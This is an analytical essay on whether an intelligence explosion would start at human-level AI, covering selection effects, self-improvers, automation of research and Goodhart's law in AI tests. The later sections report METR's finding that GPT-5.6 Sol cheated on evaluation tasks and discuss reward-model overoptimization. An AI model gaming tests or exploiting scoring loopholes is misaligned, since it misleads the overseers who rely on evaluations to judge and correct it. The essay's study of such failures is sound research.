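Many writers have argued that if human intelligence is an accident, it can't have been a very unlikely one. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, they say, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers uses this argument to support his premise that there will be AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to the history of flight, in which birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it.

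Shulman and Bostrom point out a problem with the argument by describing two possible worlds. In one, Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces human-level intelligence, by extraordinary luck. In both worlds, every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors. People would therefore observe the same thing on Earth whether human-level intelligence was easy to evolve or almost impossible. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

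How much this weakens the argument depends on a dispute about probability. Suppose that a million planets have life, and that intelligence appears on all of them if it is easy to evolve and on exactly one if it is hard. Suppose also that both hypotheses start out equally probable.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist. Both hypotheses imply that every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Finding oneself on such a planet therefore favors neither hypothesis, and the odds stay even.

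Under the *self-indication assumption*, a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. If every planet where intelligence evolves has the same population, the odds become a million to one in favour of intelligence evolving easily.

Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption. Shulman and Bostrom note that it gives us reason to think intelligence evolves easily, almost without our looking at any evidence, which some people object to. Anyone who rejects it has to look for facts about evolution that the selection effect does not guarantee.

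The intelligence of other animals is one such fact. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, although their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. Nobody had to be descended from an octopus in order to ask the question, so the selection effect does not directly explain why octopuses are intelligent. In slides on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Shulman lists three possible explanations:

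- Human-level intelligence is relatively easy to evolve.
- Evolving the intelligence of an octopus, crow or chimpanzee is easy, but getting from there to human intelligence is hard.
- The flatworm-like ancestor had an unusually extensible kind of brain. That was the lucky step, and people observe its results because they are among them.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if one rejects the self-indication assumption, the evidence is consistent with human intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many specific versions of that hypothesis, so they think it should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

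How hard it was for evolution to reach the human level is a separate question from where the takeoff point is. Human-level intelligence might evolve easily and on many planets, yet still be far below the takeoff point. It might also have required extraordinary luck, even if much simpler machines could start an explosion.

A similar selection effect applies to the first-crossing argument. Only species with something like a civilization debate intelligence explosions, so any species that debates them must be above the minimum level for civilization, wherever the takeoff point is.

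### A takeoff point below the human level

Chalmers's theoretical example of a self-improver below the human level is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which needs very little intelligence at the start. It is a program that contains axioms describing its own code and hardware, along with a formula for how well it is doing. One part searches through possible proofs. When it finds a proof that a particular rewrite of the code would give better results than continuing to search, the program makes the rewrite. The rewrite can change any part of the program, including the proof search.

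Gödel machines are difficult to use in practice because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Programmers can also test many useful changes to a program that they can't prove to be improvements. Schmidhuber wrote in his commentary on Chalmers that Gödel machines were well on the way to self-improving intelligence. Chalmers replied that their implementation lagged far behind the theory, and that he would like to see evidence that one capable of a full explosion was practically possible within the next century. The Gödel machine makes a low takeoff point conceivable, but it is little evidence that a practical system could start there.

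Evolution is an even more extreme case, because natural selection has no intelligence at all and still produced human beings. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat the process. They put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10²⁵, and calculated that simulating a billion years of those neurons' activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. (The inputs they list seem to give about 10³⁴ for the lower figure.) The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. A computer a million times faster would still fall short of 10³¹ by a factor of a billion.

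Engineers could avoid evolution's inefficiencies by selecting only for intelligence, no longer producing mutations that are always lethal, and using simple artificial environments. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would make the project easy for a 2012 computer, at least at the lower estimate, while a reduction of 5 would leave it far beyond that computer's capacity.

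An unintelligent process can produce something intelligent if it has a whole planet and a billion years, but a designer with one data centre and a few months needs to be much better at choosing what to try. For takeoff to begin below the human level in practice, a system would have to be worse than people at most things but good enough at AI research to improve on itself within months or years. Neither the Gödel machine nor evolution shows whether such a system is possible.

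### A takeoff point above the human level

Walsh raises the possibility that the takeoff point is instead so high that even a machine more intelligent than any person could not improve on itself. People might design a superhuman AI, he writes, without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Yampolskiy calls one possible reason the complexity barrier associated with self-understanding. To improve itself, a system may have to understand how it works. People have not managed to understand how they work from their own DNA, and their intelligence also depends on upbringing and education. He says it is not obvious how far above human ability an AI would have to be to start overcoming the barrier.

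Greater intelligence might not help a system understand itself, because a more intelligent system may also be more complicated and so harder to understand. If complexity always grew at least as fast as the ability to understand it, no system would understand itself. If improvement also required self-understanding, no level of intelligence would be a takeoff point.

But improvement probably does not require self-understanding. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued in his commentary on Chalmers that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design anything more intelligent. Chalmers replied that engineers could copy a brain in detail without much theory of how it works, and learn the theory later by experimenting on the copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also produce intelligence quite different from human intelligence, which would not require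 knowledge of the human mind. Developers of current AI systems already choose a training method and test the results with only a limited understanding of what happens inside the trained system.

The task would also be easier for software than the comparison with DNA suggests. Yampolskiy himself lists advantages that AI would have over people, including that software is easy to copy and that source code, unlike DNA, is quick to modify. An AI could change one copy of itself, compare it with the original and discard the change if it did not help. People who altered human DNA to increase intelligence would have to wait years for a child to grow up to learn whether it had worked. Trial and error can therefore partly replace self-understanding, though it may be slow and expensive when each trial means training a large system. The complexity barrier remains a possible reason for a high takeoff point,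 but nobody has shown that it exists or estimated where it would be.

### How unlikely a coincidence would be

One could go further and argue that a takeoff point at the human level is improbable because the human range is a small part of the range of possible intelligence, but this argument depends on the choice of scale and on how probability is spread over it. Suppose the scale is the number of neurons, from 100,000 in a fruit fly to 10¹⁵ in a hypothetical brain, and the human range is 60 to 120 billion. If each tenfold increase is equally likely to contain the takeoff point, the chance that it falls in the human range is about 3%. If each additional neuron is equally likely to be the takeoff point, the chance is about 0.006%. Extending the scale to larger brains would lower both figures.

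No evidence favors one of these calculations over the other, and neurons are a poor measure of the ability to design AI. The contingency argument therefore only removes one reason for expecting takeoff to begin at the human level, which is the assumption that human intelligence must be a natural turning point because it is ours. It does not show that a takeoff point there is improbable, or give a reason to put it lower or higher. Takeoff could still begin at the human level if something connects human ability to the difficulty of designing AI, such as people building the first systems and supplying most of what those systems learn from.

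## Reasons to think the human level matters

The contingency argument gives no reason to expect takeoff at the human level, but such a reason could still exist. Some writers think people can compute or explain anything that any machine can, which would make the human level a natural boundary. Others point out that only people have designed AI so far, and that research moves at a human pace until machines can replace them.

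### Universal computation

Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that some experts treat the human level as special because of the Church–Turing thesis, not out of vanity. In his version of the thesis, a person with unlimited resources can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with unlimited memory. He concludes that human-level intelligence is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine.

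The original thesis is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every *effective method*, meaning a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Turing had in mind the clerks, then called computers, who did long calculations by rote. Yampolskiy's argument needs the converse, that a person can carry out every Turing machine's program. This is true because a program is itself a list of instructions that a person can follow.

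But the thesis covers following a program, not finding one, and someone who designs a better AI has to come up with instructions that nobody has written yet. This kind of universality is also not special to people, since a laptop can run any program if it has enough memory. If universality were enough for takeoff, an intelligence explosion could have begun with the first general-purpose computers in the 1940s.

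Universality also implies nothing about speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is true for every combination of true and false variables. A person can do this by rote, but each extra variable doubles the number of rows in the table. A table for 50 variables has about 10¹⁵ rows, which would take a person about 36 million years at one row a second and a computer 13 days at a billion rows a second. The takeoff point depends on what a designer can build in a fixed time, so one universal designer can have reached it while another has not.

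In reply to Walsh's example of a fast-thinking dog, Yampolskiy speculates that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, though nobody can run the experiment. If that is possible, we can't learn much about what distinguishes people from other animals by considering what people could do with unlimited time.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies with a dilemma:

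1. Human brains might lack only speed and memory. In that case people can make up the difference with computers, as they already do with pencil and paper.
2. They might lack something that no such aid could supply. In that case part of the world would be inexplicable to people, and Deutsch thinks that believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the supernatural.

David Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything that any other being can. He calls a being with this ability a universal explainer, and guesses that every true AI would be one too. He expects such an AI to arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. On this view, a chatbot does not get closer to thinking by getting better at imitating people.

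Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, defines thinking as creating explanatory knowledge by guessing explanations and criticizing the guesses. He argues that all thinkers, biological or artificial, must do this in fundamentally the same way. This would put a sharp threshold at a level that ordinary people have already reached, with no superior kind of mind above it. He therefore rejects the worry that people might one day be to AI as insects are to people, a comparison very close to the one with a mouse in Chalmers's definition of AI++. Machines could still be faster and have more memory, but he expects technology to give people the same advantages.

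Participants in the online discussion raised two main objections. One was that a universal computer needs infinite memory and must be completely reprogrammable, and a brain meets neither requirement. Someone answered that people can create more memory whenever they need it. The other objection was that computing something is different from understanding it. A person with an endless notebook could work out an enormous value of the fast-growing Ackermann function and still have no idea what the result meant. A kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why anyone would want to.

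Another participant pointed out that Deutsch does not equate computing with explaining. This defence is fair, but it means that the universality of computation cannot establish that people are universal explainers. That claim then depends on the dilemma, whose first half is doubtful because a notebook may not make up for being unable to hold enough ideas in mind at once. People might have to enlarge their brains to understand some things, in which case the universal explainers would be people well above the present human level.

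Even if Deutsch is right about explanation, the takeoff point could be below the human level if a system that could not explain anything could still improve AI. Deutsch accepts that ordinary AI methods work well for a fixed goal under fixed constraints, as in chess. Some AI research fits that description. For example, making a system cheaper to train without losing accuracy is a fixed goal with a measurable result. Deutsch could answer that such improvements run out unless someone has a new idea. He might be right, but that depends on how AI research works and does not follow from his theory of explanation.

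His account of prehistory suggests that universality is also not enough for takeoff. He thinks human ancestors could already create explanations hundreds of thousands of years ago, but made almost no progress afterward because early cultures suppressed innovation so thoroughly that adults could no longer imagine doing anything new. He expects AIs that grow up in an open society to avoid this. But if he is right about the past, beings above his threshold spent most of their history without taking off.

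The threshold would also be hard to detect in advance. Deutsch doubts that any test could measure a system's progress towards thinking, though he expects people to recognize a thinking machine when they see one.

### The builder argument

The builder argument relies on what people have done instead of what they could do with unlimited time. As Walsh describes it, people are the only creatures that can build things that amplify their own intellect, and the only ones intelligent enough to design new intelligence, so the human level must be a special point to pass. Walsh objects that this "supposes its conclusion". People start an intelligence explosion only if they can design an AI capable of starting one, and the argument was supposed to show that they can.

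Past inventions do not prove that an intelligence explosion can begin below the human level. Writing, calculators and computers all amplify human thought, but people had to invent each of them, and none of them designed a better version of itself.

Chalmers made a more careful claim six years before Walsh's paper. He considers the possibility that people cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves, and replies that there is evidence against it, though other evidence could outweigh it. People can write programs, and they seem able in principle to emulate physical systems, including brains. They also seem able to improve on these systems. He infers that people are probably at a takeoff point for some capacities, such as programming. His argument relies on what engineers can do and does not assume that an explosion will happen, so it is not circular.

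The evidence that brains can be emulated is stronger than the evidence that they can be improved on. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch argues that the laws of physics allow a program to emulate any physical object as closely as one likes, and that human-level AI must therefore be possible. But a perfect emulation of a brain is only as intelligent as the original, like Hall's minds that can build nothing better than themselves. Chalmers accepts that, past a certain point, more accurate emulation does not produce more intelligence. He expects the gains to come from running emulations on faster hardware, having many work together, or modifying them.

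Walsh's best objection is that there is no reason to think machine learning will be as easy to extend as Chalmers expects. Learning algorithms often reach a limit on a task that tuning can't overcome. By 2016, deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had become much better at recognizing speech, but improvements to deep learning itself had to come from people. Walsh thinks believers in an explosion confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it.

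He is right that a system can be excellent at speech recognition or mathematics and still be below the takeoff point. The objection is weaker for a system whose task is AI research, because that task includes improving learning algorithms. Such a system might still do the job badly or run out of good ideas.

Chalmers also argues that small differences in design ability can have very large effects. He says that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This suggests there might be a threshold between the average person and the best human designers. But the comparison mixes ability with circumstances. Turing had a mathematical education and a well-defined problem that other people had posed, and someone equally able born in 1500 would not have designed a computer.

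If Chalmers is right, the human research workforce is at or above the takeoff point, so the takeoff point could be anywhere at or below that workforce's level. In the worked example, the takeoff point was 1, and people at 2 and at 2.9 could both build something better than themselves. Nothing less capable than people has ever designed an advanced AI, but for most of history nothing less capable could have tried. Chimpanzees cannot read the research, and until recently no machine could do much of it.

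### Replacing human researchers

According to the substitution argument, a better AI system is a tool that speeds up research a little while people still do most of the work. Once AI can do the work without them, each improvement speeds up the search for the next one.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) argues that the explosion would start when a sufficiently qualified AI "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory. This AI must understand its own design and think imaginatively about how to improve it. On this account, a general intelligence that was only bright enough to run a household would not start an explosion, because the speed and depth of human thought would still limit progress. The relevant human level is therefore that of a good AI researcher, which is well above the average person's.

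A related idea is Bostrom's crossover, the point after which an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their working time, so they make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google would get close to crossover only if its products helped with nearly everything its employees did.

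Bostrom models the speed of progress as optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Suppose, as an invented example, that people supply 100 units of effort a year, that an AI supplies one unit for each unit of its capability, and that recalcitrance is constant. An AI at 10 makes progress 10% faster than people alone would. Crossover, where the AI supplies as much effort as people do, comes at 100, when progress is twice as fast. At 1,000 it is 11 times as fast. Progress speeds up steadily as the AI improves, with no jump at crossover. If there were twice as many people, crossover would come at 200, even though the AI would be the same and just as hard to improve.

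Bostrom also argues that progress might speed up around the human level because recalcitrance might fall there. An AI that could read as well as a person could quickly learn most of what is on the internet, and its owners could buy it much more hardware. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 6*, a reader asked why developers would not already have used the internet and more hardware on the way to the human level. Later events support this objection, since developers trained language models on enormous amounts of internet text, using very large numbers of chips, long before those models could do the work of a researcher.

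### The tasks that remain

Partial automation helps less than one might expect, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, and that its tasks have to follow one another. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it is 10 times faster. If AI does 99 days' worth, the project takes one day and is 100 times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast:

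| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

The last column gives the strongest case for a threshold at the human level. Going from 90% to 99% automation speeds up research by the same factor as going from 0% to 90%, and at 100% the limit on the speedup disappears. An AI that could do nearly everything a researcher does would therefore make much less difference than one that could do all of it. But this depends on the AI being vastly faster than people. If it is only 10 times as fast, automating the last 1% of the work raises the overall speed from 9.2 to 10 times the original, a barely noticeable change.

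The remaining tasks may also have nothing to do with people. Researchers have to wait for factories to make chips, experiments to finish and large systems to train. Suppose this waiting takes up 10% of a project's original time, work done by people takes up another 1%, and AI does the rest instantly. The project is then about 9 times faster than before. Replacing the people as well raises this to 10 times, and after that, faster AI helps only if it also shortens the waiting.

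Loosemore accepts that some experiments may be impossible to hurry, but suggests that a more intelligent experimenter might find a quicker way to get the same information, for example by running small experiments instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk, one speaker holds that the external world limits the speed of AI development and will continue to. He considers this claim testable, though too imprecise for a forecasting question. The other, Ajeya Cotra, proposes looking at how well AI systems trained on easily collected data, such as data from games and simulations, do on messier real-world tasks. If they do well, developers will need to spend less time collecting slow and expensive data.

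The arithmetic also assumes that the tasks stay the same, but researchers can reorganize their work around whatever AI does cheaply. They might run a thousand automated experiments instead of having an expert choose the ten most promising, and the gain could then be larger than the table shows. But if only a few specialists can do the remaining tasks, and they are already fully occupied, automating everyone else's work may not speed up the project at all.

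Replacement is also likely to happen gradually. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will first build AI that is slightly worse than a full replacement for people. He expects even that version to transform the world. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reports a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The forecast dates from 2023 and covers the whole economy, so it is not evidence about AI research specifically. But in the forecast, AI passes through a range of partial replacement over several years, which fits the table better than a single threshold does.

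### Cheap copies and expensive equals

Whether AI can replace researchers depends on its price as well as its ability. Suppose that a human researcher costs $100 an hour. One AI system is a tenth as productive as a person and costs $1 an hour, and another is as productive as a person and costs $1,000 an hour. A laboratory with $100,000 an hour to spend can pay for 1,000 people, 100,000 copies of the weaker system or 100 copies of the stronger one. If the copies' output adds up, the weaker system does the work of 10,000 people and the stronger one does the work of 100. The weaker system would therefore take over the research, and the human-level system would add very little to it.

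Hardware supply matters in the same way. Loosemore points out that if the first human-level AI needed one of the world's best supercomputers, people could perhaps build hundreds of such machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. A few hundred extra researchers would not transform a large field the way a million would.

However, a hundred thousand mediocre researchers may fail to find an idea that one excellent researcher would have had, and they would also get in one another's way and duplicate work. Running many copies of a system can make up for its being slow or unreliable, especially if it is easy to check which results are good, but not for its always failing at some essential task. So the weaker system would need at least some chance of success at every task the research requires, though its success rate could be far below a person's.

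All these thresholds depend on who currently does the research. If another species had researchers as numerous and as cheap as ours but ten times as productive, an AI would have to be ten times as productive to replace them as to replace us. But a machine with a given design ability could build the same successor in their world as in ours, so the takeoff point would not change. Deutsch's threshold would not change either, because both species would be universal explainers. Universality, if it holds and if improving AI requires it, would therefore make the human level special in itself, whereas substitution makes it important only because people currently do the work that AI would take over.

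## Why passing human-level tests may not mark the takeoff point

Judging whether AI is close to replacing human researchers requires knowing how good it is at research, which is hard to observe directly. Developers usually compare AI with people by giving both the same tests, such as programming exercises, professional exams and mathematics problems. "Human level" on these tests means the score of an individual, sometimes an average person and sometimes an expert. But the takeoff point depends on AI's ability to design better AI, which is better compared with the ability of the whole research workforce.

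The measurement argument is that scores on such tests are a poor guide to that ability:

1. Among people, high scores on tests of reasoning and programming go with the ability to do research.
2. Developers choose and train AI systems partly for their scores on tests like these.
3. Choosing and training for a score weakens its connection with whatever it used to indicate.
4. So a machine could reach the human score without being able to improve on itself, or become able to improve on itself without reaching the human score.

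The third premise is Goodhart's law, which supports only the first half of the conclusion. The second half rests on Chalmers's warning that measures of intelligence that correlate with other abilities in people may not do so in artificial systems. He also acknowledges that a more intelligent system is not necessarily a better designer.

Someone who passes a bar exam has usually spent years studying law and has picked up many skills the exam does not cover, so examiners can test a small sample of what a lawyer does and assume most of the rest. That assumption is wrong for AI. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) points out that AI can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and can still lose consistently at tic-tac-toe.

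*The Mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) raises a broader objection, that human-made measures of intelligence distort what they measure. This would apply even if nobody trained machines for the tests. Chalmers defended human-centred measures, and also replied that the argument for an explosion might succeed with a less human-centred measure that people did not devise, and that Dennett had given no reason to reject any of the argument's premises. These replies are good defences of the claim that an explosion will happen, but they don't help anyone tell from a test score when it will begin.

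### Four ways a measure can fail

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It uses "goal" for what someone wants and "proxy" for the measurable stand-in.

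- *Regressional.* A high score is partly the result of error, so anyone who picks the highest scorers also picks large errors in their favour.
- *Extremal.* Strong selection leads to scores far outside the range in which anyone has checked the proxy against the goal. The assumed relationship may have been only a rough approximation, or different causes may operate at the extreme. A wind gauge, for example, might read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
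- *Causal.* Someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher can train pupils in test-taking, or simply alter their grades.
- *Adversarial.* Someone with a different goal exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

AI tests are vulnerable to all four effects. If a developer trains many models and announces the best scorer, that model's score partly reflects good luck. A model trained on thousands of questions in the style of a test may learn the style, and if the test questions were in its training data, it may have learned the answers. Manheim and Garrabrant add that these effects matter more the harder someone optimizes for the proxy, and developers have strong commercial reasons to optimize for well-known tests.

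*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal failure in AI training. Length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model, which rates answers in place of human judges, may therefore learn to favour length. Selecting answers by its ratings then produces longer answers that are no better.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes an earlier version of this classification. It calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful and questions whether Goodhart's original law was about regressional failure. That doubt is reasonable, because regressional failure is much milder than the other three types and a developer can allow for it.

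### How far a high score can mislead

Suppose that test scores and design ability both follow a bell curve among people, with a correlation of 0.7 (an invented number). Scores and abilities below are in standard deviations above the average. About one person in 32,000 scores 4 or more.

Among people who score 4, design ability averages 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. If building something better than oneself takes a design ability of 4, only about 5% of them can do it. A developer would have to look for a score of about 5.7 for the average candidate to be good enough.

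By the same arithmetic, people with a design ability of 4 score 2.8 on average, and only about 5% of them score 4 or more. So most people with the necessary ability would score well below 4.

So far this is only regressional failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest kind to beat, which can be done with Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out probabilities from evidence. Anyone who knows the correlation between score and ability can estimate that a candidate who scores 4 has an ability of about 2.8. The test is less useful for comparing candidates who score above 4, since the correlation among them is only about 0.2, but a higher score still predicts a higher ability.

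Extremal failure can break even that. Suppose now that one candidate in 10,000 has seen the answers and gets full marks, equivalent to a score of 6, and that these candidates have only average design ability, which is 0 on this scale. The table shows what happens as the developer raises the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Honest passes per 100,000 candidates | Passes by candidates who saw the answers | Average ability of all who pass | Average if nobody had seen the answers |
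|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 10 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 135 | 10 | 2.14 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.71 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.01 | 3.63 |

Raising the pass mark from 2 to 3 works as intended. At 4, most candidates who pass have seen the answers, and the average ability of those who pass is less than half what it was at 2. At 5, almost everyone who passes has seen the answers. Ordinary scores would give the developer little warning of this, because the correlation between score and ability across all candidates is still about 0.7. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about extremal failure, which is harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

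*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how a measure's errors are distributed. It treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores, higher scores tend to go with lower values of the goal.

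Whether AI tests are more like the mild case or the severe one depends on how often a model can get a very high score through a shortcut. People seldom can, because nobody can memorize most of the internet, but a language model may have read the test questions, their answers and several discussions of both. The correlation of 0.7 in the example also describes people, so the figure for AI would have to come from data on machines.

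### Cheating in METR's evaluation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described adversarial failure as unlikely in its results, because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a measure on purpose. It warned that more capable models might do so, in which case its findings might no longer apply. Four years later, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported an unusual amount of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

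Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to calculate a 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

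In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules or exploited a loophole. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The time horizon then depended on how METR scored those runs, and R&D World gives all three results:

| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
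| Successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The confidence interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

None of the three scoring methods shows what the model would have done without cheating. Counting a run with cheating as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure treats the task as beyond the model's ability, but the model may have cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids both problems but loses data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. The true horizon could therefore be longer than METR's usual rule suggests, or shorter than the other estimates.

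Whether cheating counts as success even affects how GPT-5.6 Sol ranks against other models. Under the usual rule, Transformer puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would probably put it ahead of both. Goodhart's law can therefore put systems in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem than a change of scale.

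OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. The team could have removed details, but it is unlikely to have made OpenAI's model look worse than it was. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task.

A model could earn a genuine perfect score on these tasks and still be unable to run a research project. The longest tasks take a person about a day, while a research project can take months and includes deciding what to work on.

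Even when nobody cheats, passing a test differs from doing useful work. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. Reed cites a finding that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some of the rejected solutions may work, since maintainers can reject code for other reasons, such as untidiness. But a model's score can still rise without a corresponding increase in the work that maintainers would use.

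### Goodhart's law inside the loop

An intelligence explosion requires many rounds of judging which successor is better. If AI systems judge successors by a test score, they may improve only the score.

Reed expects this to happen to AI systems that do AI research inside a data centre with little contact with the rest of the economy. He calls the result a Goodhart singularity, in which the systems appear to approach superintelligence while getting better only at tests. His argument, which he introduces as "bombastic", goes roughly as follows:

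1. AI systems get good at what they can practise.
2. For most tasks, the available text describes the task but does not record anyone doing it. Learning from it is like learning chess from the commentary without the games.
3. Learning more efficiently from data does not help where the relevant data do not exist.
4. Simulations cannot replace the missing data, because the systems cannot check a simulation of something they do not yet understand. Some of the information, such as what customers will want, does not exist until a product is on the market.
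5. So AI will become superhuman at most tasks only through use in the real world, which is slow and expensive.

As an example, he asks how a future model, Claude 8, could tell whether its new algorithm had made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. Claude 8 could not tell from the score on a test of becoming president alone.

A possible reply is that the systems could invent a learning method so efficient that they would learn everything else soon after leaving the data centre. Reed doubts that they could tell which method was best without varied real problems to test the methods on. This objection is less convincing than the rest of his argument, because developers already have many varied problems and can test a method on kinds of problem that they kept out of its development.

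Reed also makes an exception for coding because programs are text, so a record of the code is a record of the work itself. This exception is important for the takeoff point because, if AI research is mostly coding and experiments on computers, a system might improve itself at AI research even if it learned nothing about running a company or designing drones. Reed's argument is therefore mainly about how widely an explosion would spread. Whether one could start depends on how well a system can judge its successors as AI researchers.

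A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the quality of this judgement could matter. A system makes 1,000 candidate successors and keeps one. Most changes to a working design make it worse, so we assume the candidates' design ability averages 2.5 units below the system's own, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The best of 1,000 candidates is typically about 3.24 units above their average. A system that could recognize the best candidate would therefore get a successor about 0.74 units better than itself.

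Now suppose the system has access only to a test score, which has the same average and spread as design ability and a correlation of 0.7 with it. The top scorer's ability is 0.7 × 3.24, or 2.27 units, above the candidates' average. It is therefore 0.23 units worse than the system that built it, even though its test score makes it look 0.74 units better.

The same designer is above the takeoff point with a perfect test but below it with this one. The successor is an improvement only if the correlation is above about 0.77. The function f from the earlier worked example, which gives the best system a designer can build, therefore has to include how well the designer can judge its own work. A system with many good ideas could be below the takeoff point because it could not tell them from bad ones.

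More effort can overcome regressional failure. If the system makes 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000, the top scorer is on average 0.20 units better than its designer. Adding a second test with the same correlation and independent errors also helps. Averaging the two tests raises the correlation to 0.81, and the top scorer among 1,000 candidates is then 0.13 units better than its designer.

When candidates can get high scores through shortcuts, making more of them worsens the chosen successor instead of improving it. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 finds a way to get full marks despite having only average ability for the group. With 10,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one does this and wins. Averaged over both outcomes, the chosen successor is about 1.5 units worse than its designer. Making more candidates therefore makes the loop fail faster. A second test gives no protection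 if it has the same loophole.

### Results that are harder to fake

Some results are much harder to fake than exam scores. AI systems could judge their successors by those results instead, and a loop that did so might avoid most of these problems.

One of these is a formal proof. A program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a convincing style cannot make up for a mistake. But a proof only establishes the statement that someone wrote down, which may not be the one they needed. The Gödel machine has this weakness because its proofs are about the formula it uses to measure success. If that formula is a poor proxy for what people want, a proof guarantees only a better score on the formula. Most claims in AI research also have no formal proof. For example, nobody can prove that a new training method will produce a better researcher, so people have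 to try it.

Training speed is a more useful measure here than human-level tests. If a laboratory needs 100 hours to train a model to a certain accuracy, and an AI system finds a way to do it in 80 hours on the same computers, the laboratory can repeat the run and time it, whether or not the system resembles a person. It can then train 25% more models in the same time with the same equipment, which helps the next round of research.

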